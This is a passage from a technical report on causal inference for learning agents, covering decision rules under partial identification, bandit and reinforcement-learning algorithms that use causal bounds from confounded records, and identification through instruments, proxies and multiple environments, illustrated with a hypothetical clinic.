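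Including a tolerance ε for sampling error in the constraints adds an error of at most a constant times ε to the bounds, provided the effect doesn't change too abruptly between models and some model satisfies the constraints with some margin.

Any finite run can only find effects that some compatible model produces, so apart from sampling error in the data, its interval lies inside the true one. If the interval is too narrow, an agent relying on it could discard an action that the true interval would not rule out. Dorn and colleagues designed their estimators for the marginal sensitivity model so that the bounds can still be valid when some of the fitted quantities are wrong, though wider than necessary.

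## Choosing and learning with bounds

The clinic's intervals overlap, so they don't show which action is better, but someone still has to decide whether to treat the next patient. An agent that has only the file needs a rule for choosing between actions whose intervals overlap, while one that can also experiment can use the intervals to decide which experiments to run.

### Two rules for an agent that cannot experiment

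The worst-case value rule picks the action with the highest lower bound. With no further assumptions, at least 27 per cent of patients recover if everyone gets the treatment and at least 37.5 per cent if nobody does, so the rule withholds the treatment.

The minimax-regret rule picks the action with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the other action. That loss is largest when the chosen action's recovery rate is at the bottom of its interval and the rejected action's is at the top. At the clinic, treating could lose up to 0.605 and not treating up to 0.395, which are the sizes of the two ends of the interval for their difference, so the clinic would also withhold treatment under this rule. Both rules lead to the wrong choice in the severity clinic, where 55 per cent of patients recover when 70 per cent could have, and to the right choice in the coin-toss clinic.

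The worst-case value rule counts all unobserved outcomes as failures. With two actions, the minimax-regret rule picks the action whose interval has the higher midpoint, which is equivalent to counting half of the unobserved outcomes as successes. At the clinic, the midpoints are 0.27 + 0.25 = 0.52 for treating and 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625 for not treating.

The rules can lead to different choices when the source agent took one action much more often than the other. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulated bandits, the source agent picked the first arm in 30 per cent of trials and won 10 per cent of those. It picked the second in 70 per cent and won 30 per cent of those. The bounds are 0.03 to 0.73 for the first arm and 0.21 to 0.51 for the second. The worst-case value rule picks the second arm because its lower bound is higher. The minimax-regret rule picks the first because its regret is at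 most 0.51 − 0.03 = 0.48, compared with 0.73 − 0.21 = 0.52 for the second. The true values are 0.66 and 0.36, so the minimax-regret rule happens to pick the better arm, but the same records would also fit a true value of only 0.03 for the first arm.

An agent can reduce its largest regret further by randomising. If the clinic treats a random share p of patients, its regret is at most 0.605p if not treating is better and 0.395(1 − p) if treating is better. The largest regret is smallest at p = 0.395, where both bounds equal 0.239. In the severity clinic, this policy gives a recovery rate of 0.609. It is also an experiment, so anyone who records the results can estimate both effects.

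### Improving on the doctors' policy

These rules become less cautious if the analyst limits how strongly the hidden variable acts. Gong and colleagues cite Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou's *Minimax-optimal policy learning under unobserved confounding* (2021), whose method minimises worst-case regret over the treatment probabilities that a marginal sensitivity model allows. The minimax-regret rule treats nobody for Λ up to 1.84 when applied to the clinic's intervals from that model. The share treated then rises to 0.29 at Λ = 3 and 0.37 at Λ = 9, close to the 0.395 without a limit.

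For policy improvement, one measures regret against the policy already in use. The current policy is one of the options and has zero regret in every model, so the smallest worst-case regret among the options is at most zero. The option that achieves it therefore does at least as well as the current policy in every compatible model. This guarantee holds only if the true model is among those considered.

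The clinic's current policy is to let the doctors decide, and its recovery rate is known from the file to be 0.645. At Λ = 9, the guaranteed recovery rate is 0.30 for treating everyone and 0.42 for treating nobody, so the rule keeps the current policy. At Λ = 1.5, the guaranteed rate for treating nobody is 0.69, so the rule switches to treating nobody. If the severity clinic is the true model, this switch lowers the recovery rate to 0.55. The rule is meant to prevent such harm, but it fails here because the analyst underestimated the confounding by setting Λ to 1.5.

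When Λ is 3 or more, the rule protects patients but never finds the better policy of treating everyone. The agent needs either more assumptions or some trials of its own to find that policy.

### Adding bounds to a bandit algorithm

Bareinboim and colleagues use the term "causal offline-to-online learning" for learning first from records and then from trials. Zhang and Bareinboim proposed an early method of this kind for bandits, called B-kl-UCB. It builds on kl-UCB, an optimistic algorithm. For each arm, kl-UCB computes an index, the highest value still plausible given the rewards so far, and picks the arm with the highest index. An arm with few trials has a high index, so the agent tries it, and the index falls if the rewards are poor.

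The index depends on a measure of how far apart two success probabilities p and q are, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If arm a has an average reward of m after n trials, its index at time t is the largest q for which

KL(m, q) ≤ (log t + 3 log log t) / n

B-kl-UCB takes the lower and upper causal bounds, lₐ and hₐ, as additional inputs:

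1. Drop every arm whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound of any arm.
2. Try each remaining arm once.
3. At each later trial, compute the usual index for every arm, but replace it with hₐ if it is higher than hₐ.
4. Pick the arm with the highest capped index, record the reward and repeat from step 3.

Zhang and Bareinboim prove an upper limit on how often, on average, the agent picks an inferior arm in T trials. The limit depends on where the arm's upper bound lies. Here μ* is the value of the best arm and l_max is the highest lower bound:

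| Upper bound of the inferior arm | Expected number of picks, at most |
|---|---|
| Below l_max | 0 |
| At least l_max but below μ* | 4 + 4e · log log T |
| At least μ* | log T / KL(μₐ, μ*), plus a term of order log log T |

In the top row, the agent drops the arm before the first trial. In the middle row, the agent can't drop the arm because it doesn't know μ*, but the arm's capped index is always below μ*. The agent can pick the arm only when the best arm's index has fallen below μ* too, which rarely happens because an arm's index is usually above its true mean. The limit is about 28 picks in 10,000 trials and 33 in a million. In the bottom row, the limit is the same as for kl-UCB without bounds. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that no algorithm that learns reasonably well in every bandit can improve on log T / KL(μₐ, μ*) in this case as the number of trials grows.

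The severity clinic belongs in the bottom row. Its best action is worth 0.70, and the upper bound for not treating is 0.875. Even after the agent has learned that treating gives 0.70, a value of 0.71 for not treating is still consistent with the file, and only trials without treatment can rule it out. With KL(0.55, 0.70) ≈ 0.050 and T = 10,000, the main term comes to about 185 untreated patients, or 28 lost recoveries, with or without the file. The file doesn't help in the coin-toss clinic either, because the upper bound for treating, 0.77, is just above 0.75, the value of not treating.

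The cap would help in the severity clinic only if more than 30 per cent of all patients were both untreated and unrecovered, but the actual share is 12.5 per cent. The record of keen and cautious doctors lowers the upper bound for not treating only to 0.83. In the clinic with the genetic marker, the intervals don't overlap, so the agent would rule out treatment before the first patient.

Early on, the caps can lead the agent to choose the wrong action. In the severity clinic, treating has the lower cap, so after one trial of each action the agent keeps withholding treatment until the index for not treating falls below 0.77. If the observed recovery rate stays near 0.55, this takes about 75 patients. The delay matters little over 10,000 patients, because the agent needs more untreated cases than that anyway, but it would matter in a short trial.

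### Simulations of three transfer tasks

Zhang and Bareinboim tested the algorithm on three tasks with two arms each. In task 1, the source data contain only actions and outcomes, as at the clinic. In task 2, the source data come from an experiment on an instrument that influences the action, and the target agent controls the action. In task 3, the source data come from an experiment on the action, and the target agent controls only the instrument.

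The table compares three versions of kl-UCB: one with causal bounds, one with no source data, and one with naive transfer, where the agent treats the recorded averages as causal effects. The source agent supplied 5,000 records per task. Each run had 5,000 trials, and the results are averages over 200 runs. The bounds are the exact ones from the technical report.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
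| True values of the arms | 0.66 and 0.36 | 0.58 and 0.74 | 0.20 and 0.40 |
| Causal bounds, first arm | 0.03 to 0.73 | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.60 |
| Causal bounds, second arm | 0.21 to 0.51 | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0 to 0.60 |
| Regret with causal bounds | 0.47 | 0.00 | 23.70 |
| Regret without source data | 17.97 | 25.94 | 22.51 |
| Regret with naive transfer | 1,499.70 | 799.84 | 999.80 |

(For task 1, the main text of the paper prints 0.76 as the first arm's upper bound. This is probably a misprint, because the widths of the two intervals must add up to 1, even when an analyst estimates them from a sample.)

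Task 1 is the bandit on which the two decision rules disagreed. The second arm's upper bound of 0.51 is below the first arm's value of 0.66, so the cap nearly eliminates mistakes. A regret of 0.47 means the agent picked the worse arm between one and two times per run, compared with about 60 times without source data.

Each pick of the worse arm adds 0.30 to the regret, so picking it in all 5,000 trials would give a regret of 1,500. Naive transfer came within 0.30 of that, so it picked the worse arm in all but about one trial. As with the clinic's learner, the recorded averages, 0.1 and 0.3, reverse the true order, and picking the second arm doesn't correct the estimate for the first.

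In task 2, the intervals don't overlap, so the agent with bounds never picks the worse arm. In task 3, both arms have the same bounds, as Zhang and Bareinboim prove is always the case for data of that kind, so the bounds made no real difference. Naive transfer again picked the wrong arm almost every time in task 3. This is harder to explain because, with the published parameters, both values of the instrument have the same average reward in the source data.

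They also built a version of Thompson sampling that draws a value for each arm from its current beliefs and draws again if the value lies outside the bounds. Its regret was 1.14 in task 1, 0.00 in task 2 and 10.05 in task 3, compared with 8.14, 10.70 and 10.40 without bounds. It did better than B-kl-UCB in the task where the bounds were uninformative. They left a proof of its regret as an open problem.

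Gong and colleagues later proved stronger limits for a similar algorithm. If an arm's upper bound lies between l_max and μ*, the agent is expected to pick it no more times than there are arms, however long it runs. They also showed that, in the worst case over all bandits that satisfy the bounds, the regret after T trials is at most of order √(KT log T) or wT, whichever is smaller, where K is the number of remaining arms and w is the width of the widest interval. Apart from dropping arms, bounds therefore improve the worst case only when they are very narrow. With two arms and 10,000 trials, ignoring constants and the logarithm, the width would have to be below about 0.014.

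### Bounds that may miss the truth

These results assume that the bounds contain the true effects. An agent that estimates its bounds from a small file could drop the best arm and never try it again. Gong and colleagues therefore developed a second algorithm for estimated bounds. It requires a known margin of error εₐ for each arm, such that both estimated ends lie within εₐ of the true ends with high probability.

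The algorithm drops an arm only if its upper bound plus its margin is below some other arm's lower bound minus that arm's margin. For the arms that remain, it computes two indexes. The first is an ordinary upper confidence bound based on the agent's own trials. The second treats the estimated upper bound ĥₐ as if it were the average reward from 1/εₐ² earlier trials:

(n · m + ĥₐ/εₐ²) / (n + 1/εₐ²) + an allowance for chance

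A margin of 0.1 makes the bound count as much as 100 trials, and a margin of 0.01 as much as 10,000. The agent uses the smaller of the two indexes for each arm, so a high upper bound can't make an arm look better than the agent's own trials suggest. Their regret bound is of order

Σₐ max(0, σₐ² · log T − Hₐ) / Δₐ, with Hₐ = (max(0, μ* − hₐ) / εₐ)²

where σₐ² is the largest variance of the reward that the bounds allow. Hₐ measures how much exploration the source data save. It is large when the arm's upper bound is far below the best value relative to the margin of error, and zero when the upper bound is above the best value, however precise the estimate.

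They tested both algorithms on six arms over 10,000 trials, repeated 50 times, with a margin of 0.1 for the estimated bounds. The best arm was worth 0.8 and had bounds of 0.75 to 0.90. The table gives the average number of picks for the others:

| True value | Bounds | No bounds | Estimated bounds | Exact bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 to 0.60 | 32.5 | 8.6 | 0 |
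| 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.70 | 54.7 | 54.4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 to 0.78 | 368.5 | 367.0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 to 0.85 | 372.6 | 365.8 | 301.1 |
| **Total regret** | | 114.44 | 93.01 | 30.11 |

Two arms each have a value of 0.7, but exact bounds eliminate only the one whose upper bound, 0.78, is below 0.8. With a margin of 0.1, the bounds barely help with that arm either, because 0.78 is too close to 0.8. When Gong and colleagues reduced that arm's margin from 0.03 to 0.015, the agent picked it much less often. Reducing the margin for the arm with an upper bound of 0.85 had no effect.

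The bounds in this test are much narrower than data containing only actions and rewards could provide. Azizi, Boeken and colleagues prove in *Leveraging diverse offline data in POMDPs with unobserved confounders* that the widths of the bounds from such data add up to the number of actions minus one, which would be 5 here. The widths in this test add up to 1.33. Bounds this narrow would require an instrument, several source agents or further assumptions.

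The margin also covers only the errors the analyst allows for. If an analyst at the severity clinic assumes Λ = 1.5, the upper bound for treating is about 0.07 below the lower bound for not treating. An agent that relies on these bounds drops treating immediately and loses as much as the learner that trusted the recorded averages. More records would not help, because the mistake is in Λ. A margin above about 0.035 would have kept treating among the options, but a margin computed from sampling error alone would soon fall below that as records accumulate.

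Gong and colleagues extend the approach to contextual bandits, where bounds on one context can give information about others. Their algorithm first discards every reward function that violates the bounds in any context. In each context, it then considers only actions that are best under at least one remaining function. In a test with five actions, eleven contexts and linear reward functions, the average regret over 10,000 trials was 1,241 without bounds. Discarding reward functions alone reduced it to 1,100. Dropping actions as well reduced it to 515 when this was done by comparing the intervals separately in each context, and to 111 when it was done using the remaining functions. As in the test with six arms, Gong and colleagues supplied the bounds themselves, and these were narrow enough to shrink the range of possible reward functions to a fortieth of its size.

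### Bounds for a sequence of decisions

When an action also affects what happens later, its value includes future rewards. Reinforcement learning usually computes this value with the Bellman equation. Let W be the current state, Q(w, a) the expected total reward from taking action a in state w and acting optimally afterwards, and V(w) the highest Q(w, a) in that state. With future rewards discounted by a factor γ per step,

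Q(w, a) = E[Y | do(a), w] + γ · Σ_w′ P(w′ | do(a), w) · V(w′)

A hidden confounder can make both the reward and the transition to the next state non-identifiable. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the equation with one for a lower bound:

Q_low(w, a) = P(a | w) · (E[Y | a, w] + γ · Σ_w′ P(w′ | a, w) · V_low(w′)) + (1 − P(a | w)) · (y_min + γ · min_w′ V_low(w′))

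This causal Bellman equation applies Manski's argument at every step. For cases where the source agent took action a, it uses the recorded rewards and next states. For other cases, it assumes the lowest possible reward, y_min, and the worst possible next state. With a single decision, the equation gives P(A=a) · E[Y | A=a], which is 0.27 for treating at the clinic. A policy that always picks the action with the highest Q_low has a value of at least V_low in the true environment. This result requires the hidden confounder to take a new, independent value at each step, so that only the recorded state carries information from one step to the next.

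The bounds can loosen quickly as the number of decisions grows. Suppose only the final outcome counts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every step could lead to a state where success is certain or to one where it is impossible. If the source agent took the action being evaluated with probability p at each step, the equation and its upper-bound counterpart give an interval of width 1 − pⁿ after n decisions:

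| Probability of the action at each step | 1 decision | 5 decisions | 10 decisions | 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

Over a long sequence of decisions, bounds stay informative only for policies very close to the source agent's. The bounds lose less information if each decision affects only its own reward. For example, if ten separate clinic visits each have an interval of width 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the interval for their total has width 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is the same proportion as for one visit.

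Azizi and colleagues narrow the intervals by taking the overlap of bounds from the records of source agents with different policies, as with the keen and cautious doctors. They use the bounds in a form of Thompson sampling for sequences. At the start of each episode, their agent draws a complete model of the environment from its beliefs, restricted to models within the bounds, and follows the best policy for that model. In three small simulated tasks with five runs each, the bounds reduced regret, mainly in the first few episodes. Adding records from a second source agent reduced it considerably further.

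### Confounded video games

Li and colleagues applied the causal Bellman equation to twelve Atari games. Their algorithm, Causal DQN, modifies the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that learns Q(w, a) from screen images. Each recorded step updates the value of every action. The recorded action gets the ordinary update. For every other action, the update uses the lowest possible reward plus the discounted value of the worst next state, which the algorithm estimates by sampling states at random.

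A strong demonstrator played each game with the full screen visible, while the learners saw it partly masked. In Pong, the mask hid the opponent. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots look more effective in the masked records than they really are.

Each learner trained for one million steps, with five runs per game. The last row averages all twelve games on a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1:

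| Game | Demonstrator | DQN from the demonstrator's records | DQN from its own play | Causal DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −9.8 | −0.6 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 752.0 | 288.8 | 7,327.2 |
| **Average, 12 games** | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.04 |

Causal DQN scored higher than the demonstrator in seven games. In one of them, Gopher, it waited near the centre for the gopher to surface, while the demonstrator chased the gopher as it moved underground. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator may have relied on irrelevant details on the screen. The DQN that learned from its own play began to improve after about three million steps, so the masked games can be learned without records, though with difficulty.

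These scores are surprisingly good for a method whose bounds should be very loose over a long game. This may be partly because a policy needs only the right ranking of actions, which loose bounds can still provide. The equation also favours whatever the demonstrator usually did, because an action with a low P(a | w) gets most of its value from the worst case. Causal DQN may therefore behave partly like a clone of the demonstrator, and the main comparison doesn't include a cloned policy to show how much this contributes. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of confounding, because an ordinary DQN trained only on records can overrate actions that are rare in them even when nothing is hidden. The formal guarantee doesn't strictly apply either, because a hidden opponent moves gradually from frame to frame instead of appearing in a new, independent position each time.

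### Using bounds as hints

An agent that drops actions because of a wrong bound may never discover the mistake. Reward shaping uses bounds in a way that avoids this. The agent gets an extra reward for moving to a more promising state, according to a function φ that scores the states:

shaped reward = Y + γ · φ(W′) − φ(W)

The extra terms cancel along a sequence of states, so they don't change which policy is optimal, whatever φ is. A poor choice of φ can still slow learning.

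In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) use an upper bound on each state's value as φ. They compute this bound from confounded records with the optimistic form of the causal Bellman equation, which assumes the highest reward and the best next state whenever the source agent took a different action.

Their tasks involve simulated robots, whose actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint. The probability of any exact force is zero, so P(a | w) cannot be used directly. They replace it with the density of a fitted normal distribution, average over the source agent's actions instead of searching for the best one, and search only nearby states for the best next state. With these approximations, the result may no longer be a true upper bound. This error would be serious for an agent that drops actions, but in reward shaping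 it affects only the speed of learning.

They created 18 confounded environments from six robot tasks by removing one or more sensor readings that the source agent had used. The baseline was soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, with the same readings missing. Shaping with causal bounds gave a higher best score than the baseline in 15 of the 18 environments, though often by less than the variation between runs. Relative to the baseline, the scores were:

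| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without shaping | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaping with values from conservative Q-learning, which ignores confounding | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Shaping with a reward function inferred from the records | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent network with memory, no shaping | 1.93 | 0.89 |
| Shaping with causal bounds | 1.29 | 1.09 |

Shaping helped most when the missing reading strongly influenced the reward and the robot could still do the task without it. A one-legged hopper with no reading of its thigh angle scored 2,762 with causal shaping and 1,450 without it. When the hopper had no readings of its torso angle or any of its joint angles, both versions scored about 305. For a four-legged robot missing the reading of one of its rotation speeds, shaping lowered the score from 3,750 to 2,963.

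The recurrent network has the highest mean because of a few very large gains. In one cheetah environment without a speed reading, it scored 7,939, compared with 1,103 for causal shaping and 896 for the baseline. A robot with memory can recover part of the hidden information by estimating its speed from changes in its position. In the more complex environments, the recurrent network mostly did worse than the baseline.

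## Data that can restore identification, in one environment or across several

The robots with memory could work out part of a missing sensor reading from their earlier positions. The clinic sees each patient only once, so it has to get information about severity from another source: an instrument, an imperfect note of how ill the patient was, a small experiment, or the records of other hospitals. Any of these can let the clinic identify exact effects instead of only bounding them, but each needs assumptions that can be false without any sign in the data.

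### Instruments in a linear model

In a linear model, where treatment adds the same amount β to every patient's chance of recovery, the earlier covariance equation for an instrument Z gives β as a ratio:

β = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, A)

For the keen and cautious doctors, this is the difference in recovery rates divided by the difference in treatment rates, which is 0.03/0.20 = 0.15, as before. It equals the true average effect.

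That is partly luck. Treatment actually adds 0.2 for severe cases and 0.1 for mild ones, and the ratio weights each group by how much the choice of doctor changes its treatment rate, which happens to be 20 percentage points in both. If both doctors instead treated 10 per cent of mild cases, while the keen one treated every severe case and the cautious one 80 per cent, the clinic's combined file would be unchanged. But the ratio would become 0.02/0.10 = 0.20, the effect on severe cases alone. Without an assumption like linearity, an instrument generally only bounds the average effect.

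Liao and colleagues use a more flexible version, in which the outcome is any function h of the action and the context, plus hidden influences. Leaving out the context, h has to satisfy

E[Y − h(A) | Z] = 0

The instrument must also be informative enough that only one function solves this equation, a condition called completeness. A two-valued instrument can't meet it for a drug with ten doses, because it supplies two equations for ten unknowns. For the clinic's two actions it supplies just enough, one equation per doctor, with treatment rates on the left and recovery rates on the right:

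0.6 · h(1) + 0.4 · h(0) = 0.66

0.4 · h(1) + 0.6 · h(0) = 0.63

The solution is h(1) = 0.72 and h(0) = 0.57. The difference between the two values is correct, but each is 2 percentage points too high because the hidden effect of severity and the effect of treatment are not additive. An agent would still choose the better action, but a hospital planning for 720 recoveries per 1,000 patients would get 700.

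Dividing also magnifies errors. If the keen doctor's patients get better nursing too, and this adds 2 percentage points to their recovery rate, the ratio rises from 0.15 to 0.25. Dividing magnifies sampling error in the same way. With 1,000 patients, the standard error of the ratio is about 0.16, slightly more than the effect itself.

### An imperfect note of severity

A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden confounder. Suppose the receptionist writes down whether each patient looks severely ill (N = 1) or not (N = 0). The note N matches the true severity with probability 0.8 and depends on nothing else. For 1,000 patients, the file now contains these expected counts:

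| | N = 1 | N = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 370 | 130 |
| Of whom recovered | 189 | 81 |
| Untreated | 130 | 370 |
| Of whom recovered | 84 | 291 |

Adjusting for N as if it were severity gives 0.57 for treating and 0.72 for not treating. These estimates are a little closer to the true values than the recorded averages are, but they are still in the wrong order.

A better approach uses the error rate. In each row, the two counts are mixtures of severe and mild cases:

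count with N = 1: 0.8 × severe + 0.2 × mild

count with N = 0: 0.2 × severe + 0.8 × mild

The mixing weights form a 2×2 matrix, and inverting it recovers the hidden counts:

severe = (4 × count with N = 1 − count with N = 0) / 3

mild = (4 × count with N = 0 − count with N = 1) / 3

The treated group therefore included (4 × 370 − 130)/3 = 450 severe cases, of whom (4 × 189 − 81)/3 = 225 recovered. The same calculation on the other rows gives the rest of the clinic's original table, and the back-door adjustment then yields 0.70 and 0.55. The analyst needs only the totals and never learns how ill any particular patient was.

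The result is very sensitive to the assumed error rate. An analyst who assumes the notes are 85 per cent accurate gets 0.62 for treating and 0.65 for not treating, and makes the wrong choice. Nothing in the file looks odd at that value. An analyst who assumes 75 per cent can see that something is wrong, because the formula then implies an impossible 27 recoveries among 10 mild cases. Inaccurate notes also magnify sampling error. At 80 per cent accuracy, the inverse matrix multiplies the counts by 4/3 and −1/3, and at 55 per cent it multiplies them by 5.5 and −4.5. At 50 per cent, the notes contain no information and the matrix has no inverse.

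The assumption that the error rate depends on nothing else is also strong. If doctors wrote the notes after choosing a treatment, and tended to write "severe" to justify it, the error rate would differ between treated and untreated patients, and the same matrix would not work for both.

### Two notes instead of a known error rate

Usually nobody knows the error rate. Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*, credit Manabu Kuroki and Judea Pearl with showing that a second proxy can sometimes take its place. Suppose a nurse writes a second note, N₂, without seeing the first, N₁, and is also right 80 per cent of the time. The analyst knows neither error rate. For 10,000 patients, the treated group looks like this:

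| | All treated, N₂ = 1 | All treated, N₂ = 0 | Recovered, N₂ = 1 | Recovered, N₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁ = 1 | 2,900 | 800 | 1,458 | 432 |
| N₁ = 0 | 800 | 500 | 432 | 378 |

Among patients of the same severity, the two notes are independent. In a table for one severity group, the product of the two cells where the notes agree therefore equals the product of the two cells where they disagree. The full table mixes two groups, so the products differ. But one can subtract r times the "all treated" counts from the "recovered" counts. If r is the recovery rate of severe cases, they cancel out, only mild cases remain, and the products become equal. The same happens if r is the recovery rate of mild cases. The two hidden recovery rates are thus the solutions of

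(1,458 − 2,900r) · (378 − 500r) = (432 − 800r)²

which are r = 0.5 and r = 0.9. Putting r = 0.9 back in removes the mild cases, and the remaining counts have N₁ = 1 four times as often as N₁ = 0. The first note is therefore right for 80 per cent of severe cases. Putting in r = 0.5 gives its accuracy for mild cases, and the analyst can then use the matrix as before. For a confounder with more than two levels, the recovery rates are the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the same two tables, provided the proxies have at least as many levels as the confounder.

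The method fails if the nurse copies the first note. The notes then always agree, so the equation gives 0.51 and 0.62, and both error rates appear to be zero. The analyst gets the same wrong answer as from adjusting for a single note, but with apparent evidence that the notes are perfect. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues also describe an extension by Wang Miao and colleagues in which a proxy may influence the outcome. The data then no longer determine the error rates but can still determine the effect.

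### A small experiment alongside a large file

The clinic could also randomly assign treatment to some of its patients. If it only wants the average effect, this experiment is enough and the old records add little. The records become useful when the effect varies between patients and the experiment includes too few patients, or too narrow a range of them, to measure how it varies.

Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, developed a way to use limited experimental data to correct a model trained on a larger confounded dataset, even if the two datasets only partly overlap. They proved that the corrected estimates converge to the true effects under certain conditions, and tested the method on data from a large educational experiment.

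For a simple version of such a correction, suppose the clinic's file gives each patient's age, with a quarter of patients in each of four age groups and half of each group treated. A trial enrols only patients under 60. In the two younger groups, the analyst can measure the bias directly, as the trial's result minus the file's. If the bias changes with age along a straight line, the analyst can extend the line to the older groups:

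| Age | Recorded difference | Trial result | Correction | Corrected difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 49 | −0.15 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 50 to 59 | −0.19 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 60 to 69 | −0.17 | none | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 70 to 79 | −0.33 | none | 0.39 | 0.06 |

Linear extrapolation from the trial's results would have given 0.14 and 0.12 for the two older groups. It would have missed the drop after 70, which appears in the file even though the file is biased.

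The straight line is an assumption about hidden confounding in patients who were not randomised. If doctors pay more attention to severity in patients over 60, the line is wrong, and the error cannot be detected from the available data. Extrapolation also reduces precision. With 400 trial patients in each of the two younger groups, each trial result has a standard error of about 0.05. The correction for the oldest group has a standard error of about 0.17, nearly three times the estimated effect.

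### When the hospitals differ

So far the source and target agents have treated the same kind of patients. Suppose two more hospitals use the same drug and have the same recovery rates at each level of severity. One assigns treatment at random. At the other, doctors choose treatments the same way the clinic's doctors do, but only 20 per cent of patients are severely ill.

| | Clinic | Random treatment | Milder patients |
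|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded average, treated | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Recorded average, untreated | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Effect of treating everyone | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Effect of treating nobody | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Assigning treatment at random changes the recorded averages but not the effects. The hospital's milder case mix does change the effects, so even a perfect experiment at the clinic, with unlimited patients, would understate recovery at the hospital by 12 points with treatment and 15 without.

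The ranking stays the same here because treatment helps both groups. If treated mild cases recovered at a rate of 0.7 instead of 0.9, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate by 5 percentage points at the clinic and lower it by 4 at the hospital with milder cases.

A selection diagram records such differences by adding nodes, written S, to a causal diagram. An S node points to each variable whose equation or unobserved causes may differ between the environments. A variable with no S node pointing to it works the same way in all of them. An effect is transportable if the available data determine it uniquely in every collection of models that fits the selection diagram.

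For the hospital with random treatment, S points to A. The intervention do(A=a) removes that arrow, so the clinic's effects apply directly. For the milder hospital, S points to U, and the path S → U → Y stays open after the intervention. Holding U fixed blocks it, so by rule 1 of the do-calculus the recovery rates at each severity are the same in both places. With an asterisk for the target environment,

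E\*[Y | do(A=a)] = Σᵤ E[Y | do(A=a), U=u] · P\*(U=u)

For treatment, this gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. The formula needs an experiment at the clinic that recorded severity and a survey of severity at the target hospital. The survey supplies the target hospital's severity distribution, which the experiment can't provide, but it would not be enough to identify the effect from the clinic's confounded data. If neither the clinic nor the hospital records severity, the effect isn't transportable.

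### The same outcome mechanism, a different prediction

One might expect that whatever a model learns about an outcome carries over as long as the outcome's own mechanism doesn't change. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, give a counterexample with a hidden confounder. In this report's notation, with R for a private random cause of the context W and ε for noise,

W = R ⊕ U

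Y = W ⊕ U ⊕ ε

U equals 1 with probability 0.95 and ε with probability 0.05, in both source and target. Only the distribution of R differs, with P(R=1) equal to 0.2 in the source and 0.9 in the target. The equation for Y is the same in both, yet P(Y=1 | W=1) is about 0.06 in the source and 0.34 in the target.

Substituting the first equation into the second explains the gap. U appears twice and cancels, leaving Y = R ⊕ ε, so W helps predict Y only through its association with R. In the source, W = 1 almost always means R = 0, but in the target, R is 1 in about a third of the cases with W = 1. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim add a second source in which W arises as it does in the target but the outcome mechanism may differ, and the prediction still doesn't transport.

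The causal effect transports here, but the prediction does not. If someone set W to 1, Y would equal 1 with probability 0.095 in both environments, because setting W removes the influence of R. The same thing happens in the clinic when only the doctors' policy changes. The recorded average for treatment moves from 0.54 to 0.70, while the effect stays at 0.70. A predictor trained on confounded records can therefore fail in a new environment even when every effect is the same there, and an experiment in the source environment would not fix the predictor.

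### One proxy and several hospitals

Differences between environments can also help identify causal effects. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues show that data from several source environments can replace a second proxy. In their setting, the data include actions, outcomes and one proxy in each source, but only the proxy in the target. The environments differ in how common each level of U is, but the proxy's error rates and the outcome's mechanism are the same in all of them.

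Take the clinic and a second hospital where 10 per cent of patients are severely ill, both with a receptionist's notes of unknown accuracy. At the clinic, treated patients recover at a rate of 0.54 and 74 per cent of them have N = 1. At the second hospital, the figures are 0.70 and 50 per cent. Now find a score for each value of the note, such that the average score of treated patients equals their recovery rate in both places:

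0.74 · s(1) + 0.26 · s(0) = 0.54

0.50 · s(1) + 0.50 · s(0) = 0.70

The solution is s(1) ≈ 0.367 and s(0) ≈ 1.033. The scores aren't recovery rates, as one of them is above 1, but their average matches the recovery rate at each level of severity and therefore for any mix of severities. At the target hospital, which has milder patients, 32 per cent of all patients have N = 1, and 0.32 × 0.367 + 0.68 × 1.033 = 0.82. The same steps for untreated patients give 0.70. Neither calculation uses treatment or outcome data from the target hospital.

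When U has more levels, the equations become a matrix formula. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues prove that this formula identifies the effect if the proxy's distribution varies enough across the sources. There must be at least as many linearly independent distributions as U has levels. Two hospitals with the same case mix would give the same equation, and the effect would in general be non-identifiable again.

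In simulations with two sources and 20,000 records, the two estimators had average errors of 0.040 and 0.058. The errors grew as the equations became closer to redundant. An analyst can check from the data how close to redundant they are.

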